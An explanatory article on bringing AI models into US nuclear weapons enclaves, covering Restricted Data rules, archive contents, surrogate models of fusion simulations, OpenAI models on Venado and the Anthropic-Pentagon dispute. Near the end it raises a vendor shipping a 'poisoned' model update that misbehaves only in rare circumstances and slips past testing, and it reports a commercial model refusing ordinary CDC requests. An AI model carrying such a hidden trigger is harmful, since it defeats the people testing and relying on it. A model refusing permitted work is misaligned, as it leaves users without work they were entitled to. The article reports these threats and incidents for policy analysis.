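# Training AI on Classified Nuclear Weapons Data inside Government Enclaves

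## What classified nuclear weapons data is and what training on it means

The United States has designed, tested and built nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and it keeps the detailed records of that work in classified archives. The largest is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs. The laboratory's *National Security Then & Now* (2024) reports that its classified library holds tens of millions of documents, films, photographs and microfiche. Nobody may copy these onto an ordinary computer or send them to an AI company. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that companies can collect, mostly from the internet, so they have not been trained on the archive. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads a joint AI project of the weapons laboratories, complained in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories,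 one AI model* that commercial models often do poorly on the questions his colleagues need answered. Because the records must stay on classified systems, the government has begun to bring AI models into those systems.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy that Congress established in 2000, is in charge of maintaining the nuclear stockpile without explosive testing. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the design and assessment work. Staff from all three helped write NNSA's plan for AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) proposed extending general-purpose models with a body of classified weapons data. Its example for fiscal year 2024 was a "knowledge assistant" for weapons designers, meant mainly to help new hires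 find out what their predecessors had done. By late 2025 the ambition had grown. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing at NNSA, told Sandia Lab News that the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

### Restricted Data and who may see it

Secrets about nuclear weapons are protected by a statute, while most other American secrets are protected by a presidential order. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition, which the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) repeats, covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified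 or formally moved out of the category.

The definition is unusual because it covers "all data", no matter who produced the data. The encyclopedia entry *Restricted Data* traces the "born secret" doctrine to this wording. Under the doctrine, such information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever writes it down and wherever. A companion entry, *Born secret*, adds that the Department of Energy has called the doctrine controversial. Its one court test came when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing a hydrogen-bomb design that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified material. *Born Secret*, by DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), examines the case, which did not settle the matter, so how far the doctrine binds private citizens remains open. There is much less doubt inside the laboratories, and a plain reading of "all data" would also cover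 a paragraph about weapon design that a language model composes.

The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a handbook for people who review old documents, compares Restricted Data with ordinary secrets, which the law calls national security information. An executive order governs national security information. The agency that produced a document can declassify it, and its secrecy ends automatically at a set date or event unless someone has exempted it. Restricted Data never expires automatically. Only Department of Energy reviewers can declassify it, and under *42 U.S.C. § 2162* it stays secret by default until they do. Review is also slow, because Congress requires agencies declassifying historical records to check page by page for nuclear information unless the files are highly unlikely to contain any. A report from 1955 can therefore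 be as secret as one from last year, and there is no quick lawful way to clear a few million pages for an AI company to train on.

A related category, "Formerly Restricted Data," is still classified despite its name. It mainly concerns how the armed forces use nuclear weapons, and the Department of Energy shares responsibility for it with the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. Congress separated it from Restricted Data in 1954 because so many soldiers handled weapons, and rotated so often, that clearing each of them for design secrets took too long. The Department of Energy uses the label "nuclear weapon data" for both this category and the weapons part of Restricted Data.

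Anyone at the laboratories needs a clearance to see Restricted Data. A Q clearance, which follows a full background investigation, gives access at every level up to Top Secret. An L clearance, which follows checks of agency and credit records, gives access only at the lowest level, Confidential. Even with a clearance, people may see only what their work requires, a rule called need-to-know. For the most sensitive subjects, the department adds special need-to-know categories called Sigmas. Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that someone could exploit to use a US weapon without authority or block its authorised use. Sigma 15 covers the control systems that prevent this, and Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices.

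Until recently there was a fourth compartment, Sigma 18, which covered, among other things, complete weapon designs and the computer codes that designers use. The department abolished it in its order of 5 August 2026. Those materials remain classified, and readers still need the required clearance and a reason to see them. Without a separate compartment, it may be somewhat easier to assemble them into one body of training data, though the order does not give this as a reason for the change. The order also keeps a rule that nuclear weapon data may exist only on networks that restrict each item to people who need "the specific information being accessed". That rule is hard to apply to a model trained on a hundred thousand files, because there is no obvious way to restrict access to what the model learned from each one.

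Computers and buildings need authorisation as well as people. An enclave is a set of computers, rooms and cleared people authorised to handle data of a given classification, with controls on whatever enters or leaves. Weapons enclaves also rely on an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a classified system and outside networks. The gap separates classified networks from the internet, but the laboratories still use those networks to exchange classified data with one another. The Department of Energy permits secure point-to-point transmission of nuclear weapon data even at Top Secret, and Ahrens and colleagues wanted to extend the classified networks that already link NNSA's sites. However, Sigma data may not go on SIPRNet, the military's main network for Secret information.

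### What the archive contains

The scarcest records are those of nuclear tests. The Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), lists 1,054 tests from July 1945 to the last one in September 1992, including 28 joint tests with the United Kingdom. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) gives the same total, with 928 tests in Nevada and 126 elsewhere. Both counts leave out the two bombs dropped on Japan. A testing moratorium began on 2 October 1992. The underground explosion in Nevada that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was not nuclear.

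Test records are uniquely valuable for training because they contain measurements of real nuclear explosions, but there are very few of them. Ahrens and colleagues estimate that complex models typically need tens of thousands to millions of training samples. A thousand tests is at least ten times too few, and many of them had purposes other than weapon design. Plowshare, a programme on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, accounted for 27, and others studied safety or the effects of explosions on military equipment. Each test produced many measurements, so there is more data than the number of tests suggests, but not more of the variety a model needs to generalise from one design to another.

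The records are also inconsistent and scattered in ways that matter for training a model. The Department of Energy advises researchers to search under the names that places and institutions had at the time, because a search for "LASL", the old abbreviation for Los Alamos, can return different results from a search for "LANL". The compilers of the public list of nuclear tests found wrong coordinates and elevations in the previous edition, and several spellings of some test names. Since this short summary had such errors, the classified files behind it presumably have more. No single site has all the records. Los Alamos and Livermore each ran their own experiments, and according to Los Alamos, researchers at one laboratory often have to ask the other for drawings and test data.

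Simulations make up for the shortage of tests. A simulation code is a program that calculates, from the equations of physics, what a material or device will do. NNSA has spent about three decades building such codes because testing stopped. Their outputs suit machine learning very well because they are digital from the start and consistently formatted, and a laboratory that wants more examples can run the code again with different inputs. These outputs are calculations, although *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls them measurements that have never existed before. If the code has some physics wrong, a model trained on its outputs will learn the mistake. Only experiments can expose it, so the shortage of tests still matters. Large simulations also produce data faster than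 storage systems can comfortably take it in.

The design and manufacturing documents pose the opposite problem, because there are plenty of them but they are in poor condition. They include the reasoning behind decisions, the failed attempts and the workshop know-how that tables of numbers leave out, and language models learn from this sort of prose. Much of it is on paper. Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, full of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in today's weapons between 1952 and 1989. Software has to turn such pages into text before a model can use them, and it makes errors. Los Alamos had this problem with Terrier, a search tool for its classified documents. According to Bartman (2026), in *Fetching for knowledge*,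 older text-recognition programs often misread the scans, which led to wrong descriptions of the documents and a bad index. Human cataloguers would do better, but the team estimated that the job would take one person about 2,000 years. Instead, it re-scanned the documents with newer tools and had language models write the summaries and keywords, which weapons experts can then review.

The same problem has slowed the whole effort. *WRS Capabilities Booklet* (Schaeffer, 2025) describes a Los Alamos division that says it manages the nation's largest repository of classified weapons data. The division's stated priority is to make that data ready for AI by archiving, linking and managing it. The amount of usable text may be modest for now. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Sandia's first set of its own data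 for a joint training project. Developers train commercial models on trillions. Carlson's team also practised on recent public physics and computing papers and had trouble with the equations, figures and references, and older records, such as a 1958 carbon copy with handwritten corrections, are unlikely to be easier.

The last kind of data is inspection records. Weapons in the stockpile are decades old, and NNSA examines them for signs of ageing, which it calls surveillance. Ahrens and colleagues saw this as one of the best uses for a model trained on classified text: when an inspector finds a defect, the model could search old technical documents, compare the finding with a simulation of the same part, and suggest a cause. Inspection records are real observations and, unlike test records, they are still being added to. However, they presumably contain many examples of healthy parts and few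 of the serious defects the model is supposed to recognise. They also come from different sites with different instruments, and the strategy describes a single format for all of NNSA's data as probably out of reach.

### Four different uses

News reports tend to say that a laboratory is "using AI on nuclear secrets", which can mean at least four things. The distinction between a model's weights and its input helps to tell them apart. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. A model computes an output *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input, such as a question, and *w* stands for the weights. Training changes *w*, while running the model (inference) changes only *x*.

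An invented, harmless example is a report that describes how a rubber seal stiffens over thirty years in storage and is classified because of where the seal is fitted.

**Inference on classified documents.** An engineer asks a model inside the enclave why seals from one batch have gone stiff. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches an index of the library for passages close in meaning to the question and places them in the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The seal report is now in the input *x*, as well as in the library, the index, the answer and any log of the session. It is not in the weights, so the model keeps nothing of it if the operators erase the session. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains that operators of secure systems often erase sessions this way. They can also enforce need-to-know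 by having the software retrieve only documents the engineer has access to. Terrier similarly searches more than two million documents, but it returns results from them instead of writing a summary as ChatGPT would. Running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer on a classified network, as NNSA (2025) announced it was doing, is also inference.

**Training on the documents.** Here, information from the seal report goes into the model's weights, *w*. The training program shows the model a passage from the report, has it predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts the weights to make that error slightly smaller. It repeats this across the whole collection. The process is called fine-tuning when it starts with a finished commercial or open model and the new data are a smaller, specialised body of text. Afterwards, an engineer can ask about stiff seals and get an answer without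 retrieving any documents. The model may also connect the seal report with a 1971 chemistry paper that no search would have returned alongside it, which is a large part of the appeal.

The drawback of training on a report is that its content is spread over the weights and mixed with everything else, so deleting the original file does nothing to the model. Anyone who can question the model can, in principle, draw on all of that content. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares files for AI systems, told German that if an agency trains an assistant on all its secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond sells tools for retrieval, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his point holds regardless. One reason to train anyway, according to Carlson, is that the laboratories cannot easily share their datasets, which limits retrieval, but they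 might be able to share a model. Chandler, a prototype that the three laboratories trained together, is an attempt at this.

Training models on classified data is also new elsewhere in the government. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train models on classified military data. Until then, the Pentagon had let models read such data but had not allowed training on it.

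**Training on simulation outputs.** This usually involves a different sort of model and no prose. Suppose the laboratory has a code that calculates the stiffness of rubber from its temperature, humidity and age. Researchers run the code thousands of times and train a model on the pairs of inputs and outputs. The result is a surrogate model, which predicts what the code would have calculated. Ahrens and colleagues report that surrogates can be up to a thousand times faster, with only a limited loss of accuracy. Measurements from the seal report may help researchers set up or check the code, but the report's sentences never enter the training data. The weights encode the relation between conditions and stiffness. Nobody can extract the report's wording from the surrogate, but anyone with a copy of the model can use it to predict the stiffness of any seal of that kind, including seals the report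 never mentioned. If the underlying code is classified, it is safest to assume that its surrogate is classified too.

**Evaluating an outside model.** In the last case, the model receives no classified documents. A company wants to know whether its public chatbot gives away dangerous information, so specialists who have read the seal report question the chatbot and compare its replies with what they know. The report stays in the enclave and in the specialists' memories, and neither the chatbot's input nor its weights should contain any of it. Only a judgement leaves the enclave, such as a score, a warning, or a set of unclassified criteria from which the company can build a filter, as Anthropic did with NNSA's help for its classifier of nuclear conversations. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, NNSA leads the whole government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological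 risks. Even a judgement can reveal information, and so can the questions. If the specialists keep asking about one ingredient of the rubber, an attentive company will guess that the ingredient matters, so the specialists have to choose their questions as carefully as they would review a document for release.

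## Commercial models running on the laboratories' classified computers

NNSA has described running finished commercial models inside enclaves more openly than any other use of AI. This use is also the quickest to set up because the model is already trained. The three weapons laboratories have shared a classified supercomputer that runs OpenAI's models since 2025, and in June 2026 NNSA announced a test vehicle that its engineers had designed with AI. However, using commercial models makes the government dependent on software it did not build and cannot easily replace. In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, led NNSA to halt work with one of its AI suppliers within days.

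### How a company's model works inside an enclave

A language model consists of a very large file of weights and a fairly ordinary program that does arithmetic with them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The company licenses a copy to the government. Staff can then check the files and carry them across the air gap, or install them before connecting the computer to the classified network. NNSA did not specify in its announcements which method was used for OpenAI's weights. Once installed, the model runs on the government's own chips, without the company's servers.

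When an engineer types a question, software in the enclave may add passages from classified documents. It may also give the model tools. For example, the model could write the settings for a simulation, and the software could run it and return the results as text. All of this is inference, so the model's weights don't change. The answers and session logs stay on the classified network. Anything the model gets right about weapons comes from the material it receives during the session or from the public text the company trained it on.

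The isolation also limits the company's access to its own model. The best public evidence for this comes from a lawsuit over Claude on military systems, which are separate from NNSA's. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's role ends when it hands over the model. After that, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. These facts rest on Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not dispute them, though it had every reason to. Anthropic should have no more access to a model on an air-gapped machine at a weapons laboratory.

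### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network. The o-series are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The laboratory had already helped OpenAI assess o1, an early model in the series. Venado had moved to the classified network by 28 August, when NNSA announced that the models were running. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each pair a conventional processor with one suited to AI, and it was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Researchers spent its first year on open science, such as materials and disease treatment. All three weapons laboratories now share it for national security work.

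Public descriptions of that work give little detail. NNSA named plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats as subjects for the machine. Teresa Robbins, then its acting administrator, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. The announcement includes no measurement of how well OpenAI's models perform these tasks, such as an error rate or a comparison with an engineer working alone.

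It also does not specify which documents the models may read. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), based on a visit to Los Alamos in January, reports that moving to a classified network gave the chatbot access to highly sensitive nuclear weapons data. That is plausible for a machine on this network, but need-to-know still limits which files each user, or the model acting for that user, may read. The model's access should therefore vary with the person asking.

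It is hard to tell which models run on Venado today. The August 2025 announcement, the most recent official one to name any, refers only to the "latest o-series" models. In April 2026 Vox called the system ChatGPT, a product name that covers many models. In September, NNSA's administrator wrote of a "frontier commercial AI model" on the laboratories' classified computers without naming it or its maker. A model behind an air gap does not update automatically, so Venado may well be running something older than what OpenAI sells to the public.

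### Aires Tide

The most concrete result that NNSA has attributed to AI on these machines is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle 11 feet tall. It carries instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would encounter on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June as the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI. NNSA reported that its designers used both Venado and Livermore's El Capitan.

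According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and to help improve how it copes with heat and stress. The engineers 3D-printed the metal body in less than six days as seven nested pieces, which they then separated and reassembled. Sandia does not describe how the team divided the work between the commercial model and other software, or how many of the AI's proposals the engineers rejected.

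NNSA reports that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Sandia gives the same figure for cost, but says the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, when this would normally take about two years. That is a little under five times faster. Neither announcement gives the cost in dollars or identifies the earlier project used for comparison, so both multiples are best read as rough claims by the organisations that did the work.

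A bigger difficulty is that the team introduced AI and printing at the same time. Sandia says printing all seven pieces together saved significant time and money, and engineers could have made that saving without AI. To measure AI's contribution, the laboratories would have to print a similar vehicle designed without it. I suspect printing accounts for most of the fall in cost and AI for more of the fall in design time, but there isn't enough published data to confirm this.

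The flight tests were also modest. NNSA reports two successful tests in May, in which the laboratories dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia describes a drop of a half-scale version from a balloon on 19 May. A vehicle falling from 32,000 feet, roughly the height at which airliners cruise, meets much milder conditions than a weapon arriving from space. The tests gave the engineers useful flight data, but they do not show that Aires Tide would survive the conditions it is meant to measure. Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator that is not for production.

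Aires Tide is therefore decent evidence that AI can help with aerospace engineering on a classified computer, but weaker evidence about the value of the weapons archive. The government displayed the prototype on the National Mall in Washington, so at least its outward form is not secret, and neither announcement mentions any classified record that the AI needed to design it.

### Guardrails for people who design weapons

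Brandon Williams, the administrator who wrote about the unnamed model, runs the programme he was describing and had good reason to present it well. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, says that the government laboratories have a licence to operate the model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". Guardrails are measures that stop a chatbot from helping with certain requests. He adds that on the laboratories' air-gapped computers, the model's outputs are available only to the US government.

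Special guardrails make sense because weapons engineers need an assistant that will discuss weapons. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the issue. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

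Williams does not explain what the supplier changed for the nuclear laboratories. The California case describes what Anthropic changed for Claude Gov, its version for national security users. The public Claude has three protections: training that shapes its behaviour, software that monitors conversations and can intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. If NNSA's arrangement is similar, the restraint on laboratory users comes from the model's training and the laboratory's own rules.

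A company can make a model refuse fewer requests by changing the software around it or by training a special version before delivery. The second method creates a security risk because the special version would answer weapons questions more freely than the public model does. Its weights would therefore be worth stealing even if the model had never been exposed to classified documents.

### Who controls a model the government did not build

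Williams does not discuss what happens if the government and its supplier fall out, although this had happened to NNSA earlier the same year. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced the same day that his department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created so the Pentagon could exclude suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or disrupt its systems.

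The order reached the nuclear laboratories, although the quarrel had little to do with warhead maintenance. Claude was available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. Axios gives no indication that this was on classified machines. Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. A spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The previous August, NNSA and Anthropic had announced their joint classifier for nuclear conversations.

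Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results point in different directions, though they do not quite conflict in law. In California, Lin suspended the orders in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's views, and had denied the company a fair process. She also ruled that the Department of Energy and several other agencies had acted unlawfully in ordering an end to the use of Anthropic's products, which the agencies had described as merely "internal IT housekeeping". The ruling does not oblige NNSA to use Claude, and agencies may still drop a supplier for lawful reasons.

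In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority's reasoning matters beyond Anthropic because it treats a vendor's ordinary influence over its own model as a security risk. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

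Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its argument that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

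The Pentagon's second designation stands for now. It covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work on them, so it probably does not stop a weapons laboratory from using Claude. Government lawyers took a similar view of the first designation, telling the California court that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude on other federal work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The president addressed his February order to every federal agency, including the Department of Energy, but Lin found it to be unlawful retaliation and held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction against agencies carrying it out. A laboratory manager might still hesitate to build a long project on Claude while the litigation continues.

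I think the majority is right that training gives a vendor lasting influence, whether or not it read the statute correctly. But the same is true of OpenAI and any other company whose weights the government cannot produce for itself. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. At the appeals court hearing in May, its lawyer likewise suggested that trust was the main issue, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Switching suppliers does not remove the exposure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that his company's own agreement with the Pentagon prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires human responsibility for the use of force.

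A vendor cannot switch off the copy of its model running on Venado, but it can refuse to supply the next version, change the terms of the licence, or train the next version to refuse more requests. The government's lawyers also raised the possibility that a vendor might deliver a "poisoned" update. Testing should catch a new model that openly refuses work or does worse at familiar tasks. It is less likely to catch one that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, because testers would have to think of those circumstances first. A weapons laboratory can partly protect itself by keeping the old model, testing both versions on the same questions before switching, and holding licences from more than one company.

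None of those precautions would have helped much in February. NNSA lost access to Claude because the president ordered it to stop using the model, over another department's contract. Anthropic had not withdrawn Claude from anyone and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A laboratory that plans for dependence on vendors also has to plan for its own government cutting off access.

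### Oversight and the companies' interest in the data

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors Livermore, is more worried about the software's intended uses inside the laboratories. The Department of Energy has described using AI to help with safety paperwork, plan experiments and make old weapons records searchable. The group fears that a model could miss a hazard, rely on an outdated record or sound more certain than it should, leaving workers who handle explosives or radioactive material with the wrong protection. It gives no example of this having happened, but the fear is reasonable given the condition of the records. Los Alamos has already had to deal with software that misread its old scans.

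The group also objects to secrecy. Residents and outside experts check the laboratory's work through environmental documents, safety analyses and public meetings. If more of the reasoning behind a decision is contained in classified data and proprietary software, they will have less to check, even as the work speeds up. In July 2026 Livermore announced that it would lead 10 Genesis projects and join 19 others. The group says Livermore did not disclose the projects' funding, the facilities they would use or their effects on waste, energy and water.

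The government answers that people remain in charge. Williams writes that AI "can support, but never replace" human expertise and accountability. He distinguishes designing warheads, where he thinks AI can be used well, from deciding to use them, which only the president may do. The staff whom Vox met at Los Alamos were similarly calm. "They think we're building Skynet", said Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, who assured the reporter that they were not. These replies address the fear that a machine will start a war, but Tri-Valley CAREs is asking for rules on when staff may not use AI, independent checks of its results, a record of its uncertainty, and someone to hold responsible when its advice is wrong. NNSA's public statements about Venado and Aires Tide do not go into that detail, though the agency could publish such rules without revealing anything about weapons.

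Another worry is that AI companies want the data. They compete for text that their rivals do not have, and the weapons archive is among the largest collections that none of them has trained on. Inference on an air-gapped machine gives them very little of it. The companies receive no documents and, if NNSA's arrangement resembles the Pentagon's, do not see the questions. They may still learn something when a customer reports which tasks a model did badly, because they can use even an unclassified complaint to improve their next product. They also gain a reputation for being trusted with nuclear secrets, which helps them bid for other contracts. They would get much closer to the data if their engineers helped to train models on it inside an enclave, as the Pentagon has discussed for military data.

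## Training models on classified test and simulation data

Livermore has published surrogate models of its fusion simulations since at least 2020, and these models work well. Language models trained on the laboratories' own documents are much newer. The three weapons laboratories announced Chandler, their joint prototype, in December 2025, and by September 2026 they had moved the method onto classified machines. They have published training speeds but no scores for how well the models answer questions.

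Researchers can check a surrogate model's numerical predictions against experiments, but they need an expert who already knows the answer to judge what a language model writes.

### How simulation runs become a surrogate model

Any surrogate of a weapons code is presumably classified, so the best public example comes from fusion research. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams heat and compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. As in weapons work, experiments are scarce and expensive, and researchers depend on a large simulation code, in this case HYDRA, to plan and interpret them.

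Training a surrogate starts with choosing which simulation inputs to vary. *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (Anderson, Spears and colleagues, 2020) varied nine, which covered the design, the laser drive and some physics that the code may get wrong. Trying every combination of five values per input would have taken 5⁹ runs, or almost two million. The study instead used 92,630 runs spread across the input ranges. A full grid of that size would have fewer than four values per input, so the surrogate still has to fill in large gaps.

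Each run becomes one training pair. The input *xᵢ* is the list of nine settings. The output *yᵢ* is the set of results the code calculated from them, which includes X-ray images and 28 quantities, such as the number of neutrons and the moment of peak fusion. To compare the raw outputs with real data, the team converted them into the form that the facility's instruments would record. They kept some pairs out of the training for testing.

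Fitting the surrogate means finding weights *w* that bring its predictions *f*(*xᵢ*, *w*) close to the code's answers. In the simplest version, the training program minimises the average squared error over all *N* pairs:

*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ‖*f*(*xᵢ*, *w*) − *yᵢ*‖²

The program starts with random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, until the error stops falling. Anderson and colleagues add a stage, in which one network compresses all the outputs into 32 numbers and another learns to predict those numbers from the nine inputs. This keeps related outputs consistent, such as the readings of two instruments that time the same implosion and should nearly agree. When the team estimated the uncertainty of each output separately, the results included combinations that the code could never produce.

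Surrogates run much faster than the simulations they imitate. *Deep Learning Surrogate Models Outperform Simulators* (Curry, 2020) reports that an earlier Livermore surrogate cut computing time from half an hour to a few seconds, a factor of several hundred. Anderson and colleagues built their surrogate on the same design and the same simulations. Some analyses would be impractical without this speedup. In *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) sought the hidden flaws, such as a lopsided implosion, that best explained each experiment's results. The calculation needs about a million evaluations, which would take 57 years if run one after another at half an hour each. The team ran about 30,000 simulations, trained a surrogate on them, and used the surrogate for the rest.

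Speed-ups are smaller when the surrogate replaces only part of a code. In *Transfer Learning as a Method to Reproduce High-Fidelity NLTE Opacities in Simulations* (2022), a network that calculates how krypton absorbs and emits radiation made the whole simulation 19.4 times faster, with an error of about 1% to 4% in a peak temperature. That calculation can take up 95% of the computing time. When it does, no network could make the simulation more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still has to run. NNSA's figure of up to a thousand therefore applies only where a surrogate replaces nearly all of the computation.

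### Checking a surrogate against real measurements

Testing a surrogate on unseen simulation runs cannot expose mistakes in the simulation code, and these can be large. *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (Humbird, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) compared Livermore's simulations with fusion experiments on seven measured quantities and found an average error of 110%. A network also trained on past experiments reduced the error to below 7%.

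The researchers first trained a small network on the results of 160,000 simulations. The network compressed the seven quantities to five numbers and reconstructed the original seven, which taught it which results tend to occur together. They then retrained only its last two layers on 47 real experiments, each with its own simulated prediction, so that the network took in the simulated values and returned the measured ones. In this method, called transfer learning, a model learns most of what it needs from plentiful data and then adjusts to scarce data. The resulting network corrects the simulation code's predictions but does not replace the code.

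The researchers kept the seven most recent experiments for testing and trained on the other 40, adding them one at a time. The error on the seven stopped falling after about 15 to 20 had been added. A thousand nuclear tests are too few to train a large model from scratch, but this result suggests they may be enough to correct one that has already learned from simulations. The fusion experiments were an easier case, though. Humbird and colleagues attribute the early levelling-off partly to the network's small size and partly to the similarity of the experiments' results, whereas the nuclear tests were more varied.

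The drop in error from 110% to 7% also overstates the improvement over Livermore's best predictions, which would have been off by less than 110%. To save computing time, the team generated the predictions with a simplified one-dimensional model and left out the adjustments that specialists usually make to match experiments. The gains were uneven, and the error in how long the fusion burn lasted was still 14%, down from 50%. The published errors for the two neutron yields are errors in the logarithm of the yield, so a 3% error does not mean the number of neutrons was off by 3%.

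A surrogate will also give an answer for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and users can't tell from a single number that this has happened. Anderson and colleagues therefore had their model produce a range. They ran it a thousand times on the same input with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the answers as its uncertainty. They then tuned the method so that, for instance, a 90% range contained the result of a held-back simulation about 90% of the time. Because this tuning used simulations, the range covers the surrogate's errors in copying the code but not the code's own errors, which still have to be added.

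Livermore's best-known test of these methods came on 5 December 2022, when fusion at the facility first released more energy than the laser delivered (3.15 megajoules against 2.05). Kustowski and colleagues had given the shot a 48% chance of doing this, against 7% for the earlier design. A later journal paper, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), puts the chance at about 74%, according to Digital Watch's *Scientists used AI model to anticipate fusion success ahead of experiment*. One success is consistent with both figures, so it can't show which was more accurate. Kustowski and colleagues also found that later shots at the same laser energy matched their predictions, which is more useful evidence than a single shot.

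Fusion is a less useful stand-in for weapons here because its predictions can be tested directly. The facility carries out about ten full-scale fuel experiments a year, so researchers soon discover a bad prediction. A laboratory with a weapons surrogate has to rely on old test records and smaller experiments. It could follow Humbird and colleagues by training the surrogate on earlier nuclear tests and using it to predict later ones. Success would show that the surrogate works for designs like those of the past, but would be weaker evidence that it works for a new design. In NNSA's strategy, Ahrens and colleagues concluded that until researchers can establish that such models are trustworthy, high-consequence decisions should use AI only for validated solutions or with a person in the loop.

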